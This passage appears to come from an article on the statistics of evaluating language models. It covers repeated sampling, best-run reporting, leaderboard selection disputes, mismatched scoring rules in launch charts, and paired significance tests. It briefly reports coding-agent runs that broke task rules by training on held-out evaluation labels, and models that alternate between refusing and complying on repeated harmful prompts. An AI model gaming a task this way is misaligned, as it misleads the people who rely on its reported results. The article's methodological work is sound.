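Some prompts may have qualified by chance. If each of the five models had a 1% chance of failing a prompt on each attempt, there would be an 18% chance of at least one error in their 20 combined attempts. Such prompts look harder during selection than when models answer them again. The scores come from new answers, so this doesn't distort them, but the benchmark ends up including some prompts that the models rarely fail.

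The rule could also bias the comparison between companies. The panel had only one OpenAI model, so a prompt that only Google's or Anthropic's models tend to get wrong had more chances to be included than one that only OpenAI's do. Newer models may share some of their predecessors' weaknesses. OpenAI's models ranked first and second on single-answer accuracy, but they may just be better at these questions. Testing the models on prompts chosen without reference to any model's errors would show whether the panel affected the ranking.

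The benchmark shows that models make mistakes on questions most people find easy, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered every seed prompt correctly, and their average accuracy on one attempt was 90.8%. That is lower than the top five models' 96% to 98%, though the models' figure also covers the variations. Nobody has published a human family pass^4, which would require people to answer 16 related questions without a mistake.

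DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so that companies can't train on them, and calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole families of related prompts. With 136 families, the standard error of a score of 92.4% is at most about 2.3 points. DeepMind is also running a public competition to collect more questions that current models get wrong. If it adds them to a later version, scores on that version could fall even if no model has become less reliable.

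### When the worst answer is what counts

In a safety test, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries is pass@k with harmful answers counted as successes. It also equals 1 minus pass^k for safe answers. If a yes is a harmful answer, model A has an 83% chance of giving at least one in five tries. Model B's chance is 100% on a quarter of the prompts and zero on the rest, for an average of 25%.

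This worst-of-k score is the right one when somebody will really get k answers and one bad answer does most of the damage. For example, if an agent that might delete a company's only copy of its records runs 200 times a month, the company needs to know the chance of at least one deletion in 200 runs, since a second deletion hardly matters. But if a chatbot is occasionally rude, each rude reply does about as much harm as the one before, so the company can multiply the average rate by the number of conversations and doesn't need the worst of k.

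The value of k should reflect how people will use the model. People who want a harmful answer can ask again after a refusal, and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites evidence that models often switch between refusing and complying when given the same harmful prompt repeatedly. If a service suspends an account after five refused requests, k = 5 is a reasonable choice for a single account, and a score for k = 10,000 would describe someone with thousands of accounts.

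A large k also makes the judge's mistakes more likely to change the result. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 safe answers, which would make the prompt count as a failure. The tester should have people read the flagged answers, or at least have the judge grade them again, since there are usually few enough to make this practical.

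### Failures too rare to see

A few repeats will usually miss a rare failure. If a model fails an item 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in five answers is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. About 95 times in 100, the tester will see five good answers and may conclude that the item is safe. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) is about prompts that look free of failures after a few answers but are not.

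To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure with rate q, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

answers, which is close to 3/q when q is small. For a 1% failure rate, that is 299.

| Failure rate | Chance of seeing one in 5 answers | In 100 answers | Answers for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | ~100% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

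By the same rule, if 299 answers contain no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. That may reassure someone who will ask once, but not someone planning for a thousand uses, because a rate just under 1% would almost certainly produce at least one failure among them. Angell and colleagues took 10,000 answers per request, which was enough to detect rates down to about 0.03%.

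Pooling answers across prompts can help a tester detect that a model sometimes fails, but it may not show which prompts are at risk. Suppose a tester takes five answers to each of 100 prompts, and every prompt has a 1% failure rate. The tester has a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure among the 500 answers, but about 95 of the prompts will show none, even though they are as likely to fail as the others. If only one prompt has the 1% rate and the rest never fail, the chance of seeing a failure falls to 4.9%.

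Demonstrating very high reliability, such as "five nines" or 99.999% success, takes about 300,000 answers in a row without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studies rates in this range on maths problems generated from templates, with a majority vote over several answers to each problem. Producing new answers for every vote would have cost too much, so each vote uses answers drawn at random from a stored set. This is a sensible way to estimate how often a vote goes wrong if the stored answers include some errors, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes once in 10,000 answers if none of the stored answers contains it.

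## Reporting the best run

Some testers run a whole test several times and publish only the highest score, which is called *best-run reporting*. Others do this unintentionally, by rerunning a test after a disappointing score and keeping the better result. The tester chooses a complete run rather than the best answer to each item, so the model did achieve the published score with one answer per item. However, that score is too high on average because lucky runs are more likely to score highest.

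### How much the best run adds

Suppose the runs are independent and each score V comes from the same distribution. The highest of n scores is no more than v only if all n scores are, so

P(highest ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ.

A single run has a 50% chance of beating the model's median score, but the best of five has a 97% chance. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the gain for other numbers of runs, and its size in points when the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the median Bjarnason and colleagues measured for coding agents.

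| Runs | Gain in standard deviations | Gain in points | Model A's expected best score | Chance of beating an equal model run once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 34% | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 35% | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 37% | 91% |

The gain keeps growing, to 2.8 points with 20 runs and 3.4 with 50. An average stabilizes as runs accumulate, but a best score depends on the number of runs, so readers who don't know that number can't tell what the score estimates.

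The last column doesn't depend on the bell curve. If one model has one run and an equally good model has n runs, each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The model with one run comes first with probability 1/(n + 1), so the model with n runs comes first with probability n/(n + 1). The model with one run would have to be about 1.7 points better to have an even chance against the best of five.

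Model B scores 25% on every run, so its best of five is also 25%. If a yes is a correct answer, publishing the best of five doubles model A's lead from 5 points to 10. If a yes is a harmful answer, the best run is the one with the lowest score, which for model A is also about 25%. The two models then look equally safe, although model A gives harmful answers more often. In both cases, reporting the best run favors the model whose scores vary more.

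Reporting the best run also inflates scores more on small tests, where scores vary more between runs. Taking the best of five runs adds about 11 points to model A's score on 25 prompts, but only 1.7 on 1,000.

If two laboratories both publish the best of five runs, both scores will be too high, but comparing them would not reveal this. The best of five varies only about two thirds as much as a single run, so the two scores will tend to agree more closely than if each laboratory had run the test once.

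### What the other runs can show

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 106 office tasks in working business software. In one task, the agent has to approve an expense claim in a personnel system, enter the bill and payment in an accounting program, and log the result in a customer database. The agent's score is the weighted share of checks it passes. These are the results for five of the models on that task.

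| Model | Scores | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 High | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Shi and colleagues argue that models with the same best score, such as Opus and Qwen at 0.80, can differ greatly in reliability. Qwen's other runs show that it doesn't reliably score 0.80. But the study lists only one run for Opus, which might have done as badly as Qwen did in its other runs if it had been run again.

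Gemini and GPT-5.4 both average 0.30, but Gemini's best score is 0.40 higher because it had three runs and GPT-5.4 had one. Scores for a whole test vary much less, since good and bad luck on 106 tasks partly cancel out.

### Fifty-two identical runs

Three runs give little information about how a system's scores are distributed. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of six pairings of a coding agent and a model 52 times. The task was always to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late. They scored the finished programs on a million flights that the agents never saw. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

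The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared three-run averages for two agents using the same model, the worse pairing had the better average 28% to 44% of the time.

Keeping the best of three runs raised the median score by 0.0081, and keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. The bell-curve formula predicts slightly more, about 0.009 and 0.016. These figures exclude ten of the 312 runs because their programs broke the rules of the task. Five programs had trained on labeled flights reserved for evaluation, and five made each prediction depend on the other flights in the batch.

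Those ten runs included the seven highest scores in the study. Removing them cut the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695, a fall of more than five standard deviations, but narrowed the gap between the best and worst pairing averages only from 0.0098 to 0.0095. A best-run score is therefore far more sensitive than an average to a few runs with wrongly inflated scores. If every run had the study's overall 3.2% chance of breaking the rules, a set of ten would include at least one such run 28% of the time.

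### Choosing among versions of a model

A developer may also train several versions of a model, test them all and publish only the winner's score. Versions can differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be real. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of t, and the noise in each measured score has a standard deviation of s. If both follow bell curves, the winner's measured score will exceed the average version's by

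(gain from the table) × √(t² + s²),

and on average a share s²/(t² + s²) of this lead is luck. With t at 2 points and s at 1.5, the best of five versions leads by 2.9 points, of which about 1.9 are real and 1.0 is luck.

The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that rates models by users' votes. Users enter a prompt and choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies tested many unreleased versions there and published a score only for the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found no private versions from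 academic laboratories. They could not see the private scores, so their count does not show how much any company gained.

In a test of the possible gain, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 versions and keeping the best added about 50 points. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for ten versions, which is inconsistent with the simulation result.

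LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. The current version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates individual votes instead. In LMArena's own simulation, 50 tests with 3,000 votes produced a gain of about 11 points, which shrank toward zero as new votes arrived. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, says that this simulation used identical versions, and argues that helping a company find a truly better version is one purpose of a benchmark.

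LMArena's 11 points are all luck, while the other simulation's 50 points include real differences between versions. By the formula above, a 50-point gain from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between their measured ratings. The published intervals for the identical copies imply that noise alone has a standard deviation of about 11 points. If both figures are realistic, luck accounts for only about 8 of the 50 points, so LMArena is probably right that luck adds little. But a company that tests 20 versions still has a large advantage over one that tests only one, even if its average version is no better.

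LMArena also pointed out that the 17-point difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since their intervals overlap. But a company that publishes the higher of two such scores benefits from that noise. Willison objected that LMArena's first public replies had avoided the question of unpublished scores.

The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. LMArena says its rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company. The policy that LMSYS (2024) published that month described private tests of unreleased models. But LMArena didn't promise to state explicitly that companies could test several versions until after the paper appeared. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* now says so. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

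The rules have since changed. The renamed leaderboard's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a score based on votes from before a model's release to be marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If the older votes stay in the calculation, the new votes reduce the effect of luck on the score but don't remove it. For example, an 11-point bias after 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after another 2,000.

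When a company lists a score before release, it must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. This rule addresses a problem from April 2025, when LMArena said that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version customized to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Companies may still test several versions and withdraw them, and Arena gives the results only to the company concerned. Singh and colleagues had asked for every result to be published permanently and for a limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Without either, readers can't tell how many versions a company tested to get its best score.

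### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

The top score on a leaderboard is likely to be too high, even if every developer tests one version once and publishes the result, because the highest of many noisy scores has probably benefited from luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the result down to account for the full benchmark's larger size.

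On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries, the correction lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 records set on that test in 2025 beat the previous record by less than this 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it was largest on a test with only 50 tasks and 81 models. Xu and colleagues used stored answers, so they measured only the luck of which tasks were in the test. Any gain from rerunning a model and hiding the worse scores would be additional.

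### Two arguments for best runs

A tester might drop a run because a provider's outage made half the requests fail, so the score mostly reflects the outage. But testers tend to look for faults after a low score, not a high one. Suppose a tester reruns the test whenever the first score is below the model's true average, and keeps the second score whatever it is. Even if nothing broke, the published score will be 0.4 standard deviations too high on average, or 0.6 points when the standard deviation is 1.5 points.

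Faults can raise scores too, so the same checks have to cover every run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka traced how every program used its data, including programs with ordinary scores. In a smaller part of their study, three runs never started because the service rejected the agent's requests. They left these runs out of the quality averages but still reported them, since a customer using the same agent and model could have the same problem.

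A best run is a poor estimate of the most a system can achieve, although some also defend reporting it on that ground. It shows only that the system can reach that score at least once. The estimate is too low for users who can try again and recognize a good answer. Model A's best of five runs is about 35%, for example, but its pass@5 is 83%. Other users will find it too high, because they cannot choose a run in which hundreds of unrelated tasks happened to go well.

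The argument is much stronger when a run produces something people can keep. In the flight study, each run produced a program, so an airline could pay for three attempts, check the programs against the rules and use the best one from then on. The gain of 0.0081 from three attempts applies to this procedure, because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose the program on one set of flights and scored it on another. But both sets came from the same year, and the gain was only 0.0022 on flights from the following year.

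### Ways to remove the luck

A tester who runs one model repeatedly should set the number of runs and the exclusion rules in advance, then publish the average and every score. An exclusion rule should specify a fault, such as more than 2% of requests still failing after three retries. The tester should apply the rule to high and low scores alike and report how many runs it removed.

If a developer publishes only the best score but gives the number of runs, readers can use the table to estimate how far that score exceeds the model's mean score, m. If they don't know the standard deviation, they can use its upper limit, which is √(m(1 − m)/N) for independent answers to N fixed items. For a mean near 70% on 500 items, the limit is 2.0 points, so the best of five runs is at most about 2.4 points too high on average.

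When the tester is choosing between versions, the usual remedy is to select on one set of items and report the score on another. Xu and colleagues tried this by repeatedly splitting each benchmark in half at random. The winning model's score on the half used to select it differed from its score on the other half by an average of 2.38 points, and their correction reduced the difference to 0.73. If the versions are repeated runs of one model, the chosen run's expected score on new items is the model's average. Rerunning the winner on the original items is less thorough, because it removes the luck in the answers but not the advantage of a version that won because those particular items suited it.

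*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) showed that, for earlier neural networks, a team that trains more models tends to find a better one, even when it selects a model on one set of data and reports its score on another. The improvement is real, but the results of teams that trained different numbers of models are not directly comparable.

In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed publishing a curve of the expected best score for each number of versions tried. The tester can draw it without any extra runs. Suppose five randomly chosen versions score 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72. For one try, the curve starts at their average, 70. For two tries, it rises to 70.8, the average of the higher score across all 25 ways to draw two scores with replacement.

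In one of their examples, logistic regression, a simple text classifier, had a higher expected best score than a neural network for up to about ten tries, and the neural network did better with more. Readers who could run only five tries would not have learned this from a paper that reported only the best of 50. They also checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference and found that only 10% gave the number of tries.

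Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, because some of the draws pick the same version twice. Using only pairs of different versions removes the bias and gives 71.0 in the example. But a follow-up by the original group, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. A small bias can matter less than a large random error in such comparisons.

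These curves suit a developer who will train several versions and keep one. When the runs are repeats of a single finished model, the later points on the curve only show how much the best score rises by chance as runs are added, so the tester should report the first point, which is the average score.

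## Comparing models fairly

Two scores are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. A model that says yes 30% of the time on every prompt scores 30% if its answers are averaged, 22% if each prompt gets the majority label from three answers, and 66% if one yes in three answers is enough. A chart that scored each model by a different rule could therefore show a 44-point gap between two identical models.

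Comparing models using different numbers of answers causes the same problem under every rule except averaging. Ortin compared two models on HumanEval by running each until the 95% interval around its average was at most 1 point wide. That took 30 runs for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 67 for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Their averages, 93% and 82%, are still comparable, but their best runs would not have been, because Qwen had 37 more chances to get a high score by luck.

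### The Grok 3 chart

The best-known dispute over mismatched rules arose in February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3. Kyle Wiggers covered it for TechCrunch in *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025). xAI had published a chart in which two Grok 3 reasoning models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a maths competition. OpenAI employees objected that the chart included consensus scores over 64 answers (cons@64) for the Grok models but not for o3-mini-high. With one answer per question, both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high.

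Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, though those compared OpenAI's own models with each other. His reply suggests the practice was common, but it doesn't address the objection that this chart favored Grok.

A model's consensus score can be far above its average score. Suppose a model is always right on one half of the questions. On the other half it is right 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer makes up more than 10% of its answers. Its average is 70%, but the right answer is almost always the most common among 64 samples, so its cons@64 is close to 100%. AIME suits consensus scoring well because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can scatter widely.

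Someone outside both companies redrew the chart with consensus scores for nearly every model, which removed the mismatch. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that readers still didn't know how much compute each model had needed for its best score.

### Where a rival's score comes from

Developers usually launch a model with a table comparing it with its rivals, and they often take the rivals' scores from elsewhere. Marie (2026) examined four such tables in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published within days of each other around the start of September 2026. Google stated that most scores for other companies' models were those companies' own figures. Meta chose among its own tests, public leaderboards and the developers' figures. OpenAI's table repeated whole sets of numbers from Anthropic's.

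Marie sees nothing improper in quoting a published score, which may even be fairer than rerunning a rival's model in an unfamiliar set-up. The objection is that the new model may be freshly tested with carefully tuned settings while its rivals get older or less favorable results. Published scores for the same model can also differ widely on what appears to be the same test. Meta's table listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 46.7% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, while Anthropic's listed it at 19.6%. OpenAI's own figure was 18.1%, according to a Vellum blog post on GPT-6 Astra. Chance differences between runs could explain the 1.5-point gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures, but not the 27-point gap between Meta's and Anthropic's. Meta probably used a different version of the test, different tools or a different budget.

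The November 2026 launches of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raise the question of how to handle invalid outputs. OpenAI claimed that Astra led Fable by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. It added that Fable's leaderboard results excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Fable has strict safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and when such safeguards intervene, a different model may answer instead.

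Testers have handled such interventions in at least three ways. The leaderboard left the tasks out. A Vellum blog post on Fable 5.1 reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 scored zero on AutomationBench wherever its safeguards intervened. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* labels the tested system "Default Fallback", so its score presumably includes the fallback model's answers.

Suppose a model answers 91 of 100 tasks itself and solves 50 of them, while a fallback model answers the other nine and solves four. The score is 55% if the tester leaves out the nine tasks, 50% if they count as failures, and 54% if the fallback's answers count. This range is about as large as the lead OpenAI claimed. Counting the fallback's answers makes sense for a customer, who will receive them too. A researcher who wants to compare the underlying models should leave the same nine tasks out of both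 scores and report how many were dropped.

These rules work only if the tester knows which model answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers of Fable 5 couldn't readily tell, and that the fallback rate on ProgramBench was 100%. Readers of any launch table should check its notes for the number of runs, whether the score is an average or a selected run, and whether rival models were scored the same way.

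### Taking the difference item by item

When two models have answered the same items, the tester can compare them on each item separately. The paired method has four steps.

1. Average each model's answers to each item.
2. Subtract one model's average from the other's to get a difference dᵢ for each item.
3. Average the differences over the N items. This is the estimated gap between the models.
4. Divide the standard deviation of the differences by √N. This is the standard error of the gap on new items of the same kind.

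Here are two invented models, X and Y, with four answers to each of eight items.

| Item | X right | Y right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +0.75 |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +0.50 |
| 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | +0.25 |
| 7 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | −0.50 |
| 8 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

X averages 62.5% and Y averages 50%, so the gap is 12.5 points. The per-item differences have a standard deviation of 37.8 points, which gives a standard error of 37.8/√8, or 13.4 points. With only eight items, the 95% interval extends 2.4 standard errors each way instead of 2, so it runs from about −19 to 44 points and is compatible with either model being better.

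If the tester ignored the pairing and combined the two models' separate standard errors, the result would be 22.7 points. That is too large because it treats the difficulty of the items as a source of uncertainty about the gap. Items 1 to 3 are easy for both models and item 8 is hard for both, so another mix of easy and hard items would move both scores in the same direction. In symbols,

variance of the difference = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y,

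and the covariance is positive when the same items are hard for both.

Pairing helps most when the models are similar. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model gets worse when engineers compress it to run faster. If both versions are right about half the time and their marks differ on 10% of items, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, so a tester could dismiss a real decline as noise.

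The paired method doesn't require equal numbers of answers from each model. With 4 answers per item from X and 20 from Y, the averages would still estimate the right quantities, and the spread of the differences would reflect the extra noise in X's averages.

If the tester only wants to know which model is better on these eight items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of the two models' fixed-test variances, which is 7.2 points.

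### McNemar's test

When each model has a single right-or-wrong mark per item, there is a simpler test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the items that both models got right and those that both got wrong, since these don't favor either one. Let b be the number of items that only X got right, and c the number that only Y got right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The *p-value* is the probability that b + c coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if this is below 5%. When there are many disagreements, that roughly means

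(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84.

Suppose models X and Y each answer 100 items once and disagree on ten, with X right on seven and Y on three. Ten fair coin tosses split 7–3 or more unevenly, in either direction, 34% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that X is better.

Kübler and colleagues show what happens if a tester counts repeats as new items in this test. They consider a model that gets the same marks on every rerun, as it might at temperature 0. Three runs of the example would then turn the 7–3 split into 21–9 and lower the p-value from 34% to 4%. Ten runs would make the split 70–30 and the p-value about 0.008%. The tester could make the p-value as small as desired by adding runs, without learning anything new about either model.

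Answers that vary between runs add some information, but the p-value is still too small for conclusions about new items, for the same reason that pooled intervals are too narrow.

To correct this, the tester first averages the answers to each item, as in the paired method, and then applies a *sign-flip test*. If the models are equally good, the labels X and Y can be swapped on any item, reversing the sign of that item's difference. The tester reverses the signs at random thousands of times and recomputes the average difference each time. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. To avoid a p-value of exactly zero, Kübler and colleagues add 1 to both the count of such averages and the number of trials.

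In the eight-item example, only four differences are nonzero, so there are 16 combinations of signs and no need for random draws. Eight of the 16 give an average at least as far from zero as 12.5 points, so the p-value is 50%. Kübler and colleagues count only one direction because they are looking for damage, not improvement. Under that rule, the p-value would be 25%.

### Three runs of a bug classifier

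Three-run studies often combine majority labels with McNemar's test. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) is one example. Six models classified 428 user-filed software reports as describing a bug in the project's own code, a bug caused by something outside it, or no bug at all. Each model ran three times with each of three prompts at a temperature of 0.2.

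The researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the three runs, and gave each report the label that at least two runs had produced. They then used McNemar's test on these labels to compare prompts. One revised prompt was significantly better than the original for four of the six models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the improvement was only about four reports and was not significant.

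They also adjusted the p-values for the number of tests, since running many tests makes false alarms likely. Launch tables have the same problem. Vonk counted fourteen benchmarks in Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, 2026). If two equally good models were compared on fourteen independent benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 51%.

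Majority-vote labels discard some information. If a report gets three right answers with one prompt and two with another, both labels are right and McNemar's test counts no disagreement. The loss was probably small in Gupta and colleagues' study, because all three runs agreed on 89.5% of reports on average. It was much larger when Kübler and colleagues compared a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B with the original, using grades from 0 to 1. The p-value was 0.001% with the full scores and 4.2% when they first reduced each score to a pass or a fail. Gupta and colleagues could have kept the information by giving each report a score of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 and using the sign-flip test.

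Their last comparison uses different rules for turning repeated runs into a score. They built a pipeline that first asks a model whether the report describes a real bug, has another model check the answer if it is no, and uses a further step to decide where the bug came from. The best pipeline got 82.7% of reports right, compared with 81.5% for the best single prompt, but the pipeline's score comes from one run and the prompt's from a majority vote over three.

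That mismatch probably puts the pipeline at a slight disadvantage, since voting tends to help a classifier that is usually right. Invalid outputs also hurt the pipeline more, because an unreadable answer from it counts as wrong, while two good runs of the single prompt can outvote an unreadable one. Other differences favor the pipeline, which uses two or three model calls for each report and was designed by studying errors on the same 428 reports.

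A difference of 1.2 points is only about five reports. Even if the two systems disagreed on just those five, equally good systems would produce a 5–0 split in one direction or the other 6% of the time. With more disagreements, the same net gain would be weaker evidence. A net gain of five items therefore can't pass the usual 5% threshold in the two-sided test, whatever the size of the dataset.

### Comparing a model with itself

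A tester can measure the noise in a comparison by running the same model twice. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B a second time on 25,282 items with the same command. The second run lost 163 right answers and gained 168, so the score hardly changed. Nearly all the changes were on one maths test, where 6.6% of the marks changed. On four of the six tests, no marks changed. When they moved the model to another type of GPU, 690 marks changed.

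The number of changed marks is a poor sign of damage. Storing part of the model's working memory at lower precision changed 2,283 marks, with 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains. By McNemar's test, an undamaged model would have about a 0.002% chance of showing so many losses. Another compressed version changed almost as many marks, 2,201, but its gains and losses nearly balanced, and the test found no damage.

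OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b answered every question on two tests 24 times. A rerun scored 0.47 points higher than the first run, while a version with lower-precision memory scored 0.16 points lower. Without the rerun, someone might have blamed the lower precision for the 0.16-point drop, which is well within the noise.

If a model already has several runs, the tester can split them randomly into two groups and compare the groups as if they came from different models. Both groups should include runs from every day of testing. If the groups still differ clearly, something else has changed, perhaps the provider's software or the judge.

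However, this check can't catch the error of counting repeats as new items. A model has the same rate as itself on every item, so repeats are independent evidence when both sides are the same model. The error appears only when the tester compares two different models. The check also can't show how much the gap would change with other items.

### What "equal" should mean

The simplest way to treat models equally is to allow each the same number of answers. This matches the experience of a user who asks once, and it prevents a developer from gaining points by voting or trying again. But one answer from a reasoning model can use far more computation than one from another model. On its index of nine tests, Artificial Analysis counted 275 million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. A model that writes a long chain of thought may try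 several approaches within one answer.

Comparing models at equal cost deals with that objection, and cost is what matters to a buyer with a fixed budget. Equal prices per token do not guarantee equal cost. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same prices for Fable. Yet OpenAI put Astra's cost on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of Fable's. If both models' costs were calculated at those prices, most of the difference must come from how much text each model read and wrote.

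Astra costs 5% as much as Fable, so it could attempt each task 20 times for the price of one attempt by Fable. How much this would help depends on whether the user can recognize a success, and on whether the failures are spread out like model A's or fixed like model B's. To compare the models fairly at equal cost, evaluators therefore have to specify how the cheaper model uses its extra attempts, and redo the comparison when prices change.

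The third option is to let each developer choose the settings. Developers know their own models best, and a badly chosen set-up can make a good model look weak. Marie cites research in which a better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points. This approach suits tests of the most a model can do, but a developer may spend far more time tuning its own model than a rival's. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, OpenAI reported 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1. According to Vellum's post, OpenAI noted that the Claude runs used modified settings, but readers can't tell from that how much of the gap is due to the models. It would be fairer to let every developer submit settings in advance, under a common limit on cost and attempts.

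Plotting score against cost avoids having to choose a single budget. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) identifies the models on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning those that no other model beats on score without costing more. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the index, the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task, but a ranking by score alone would show a tie. The points still need error bars and should all use the same reduction rule, because a cheap model scored on the best of several runs would look like better value than it is.

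### What to report

SafeLLM4SE, Ortin's reporting standard, states the purpose of each piece of information it requires. The list below condenses the standard and adds entries for comparing models.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Each model's score and the rule that produced it | An average, a majority label and a best run measure different things. |
| Answers per item, and the rule for when to stop | A tester who stops as soon as one model is ahead favors that model. |
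| Standard deviation between runs | Two models with the same average may differ in how steady they are. |
| The paired difference, its 95% interval, and whether it covers these items or new ones | A gap can be real on one test without extending to other items. |
| Model ID, provider and dates | The provider may change the model or the software around it. |
| Prompts, reasoning effort, temperature, tools and any seeds | Each of these can change the answers, and another tester needs them to repeat the work. |
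| Version of the test and method of marking | Two scores may share a test's name but not its questions or rules. |
| Number of refusals, errors, unreadable answers and fallbacks, and how each counted | Readers can recalculate the scores under another rule. |
| Tokens used and total cost | A higher score may come from more computing. |
| Source of every rival's score | A score from elsewhere may come from a different set-up. |
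| Number of successes and answers for each item and model | Others can run the paired test themselves. |
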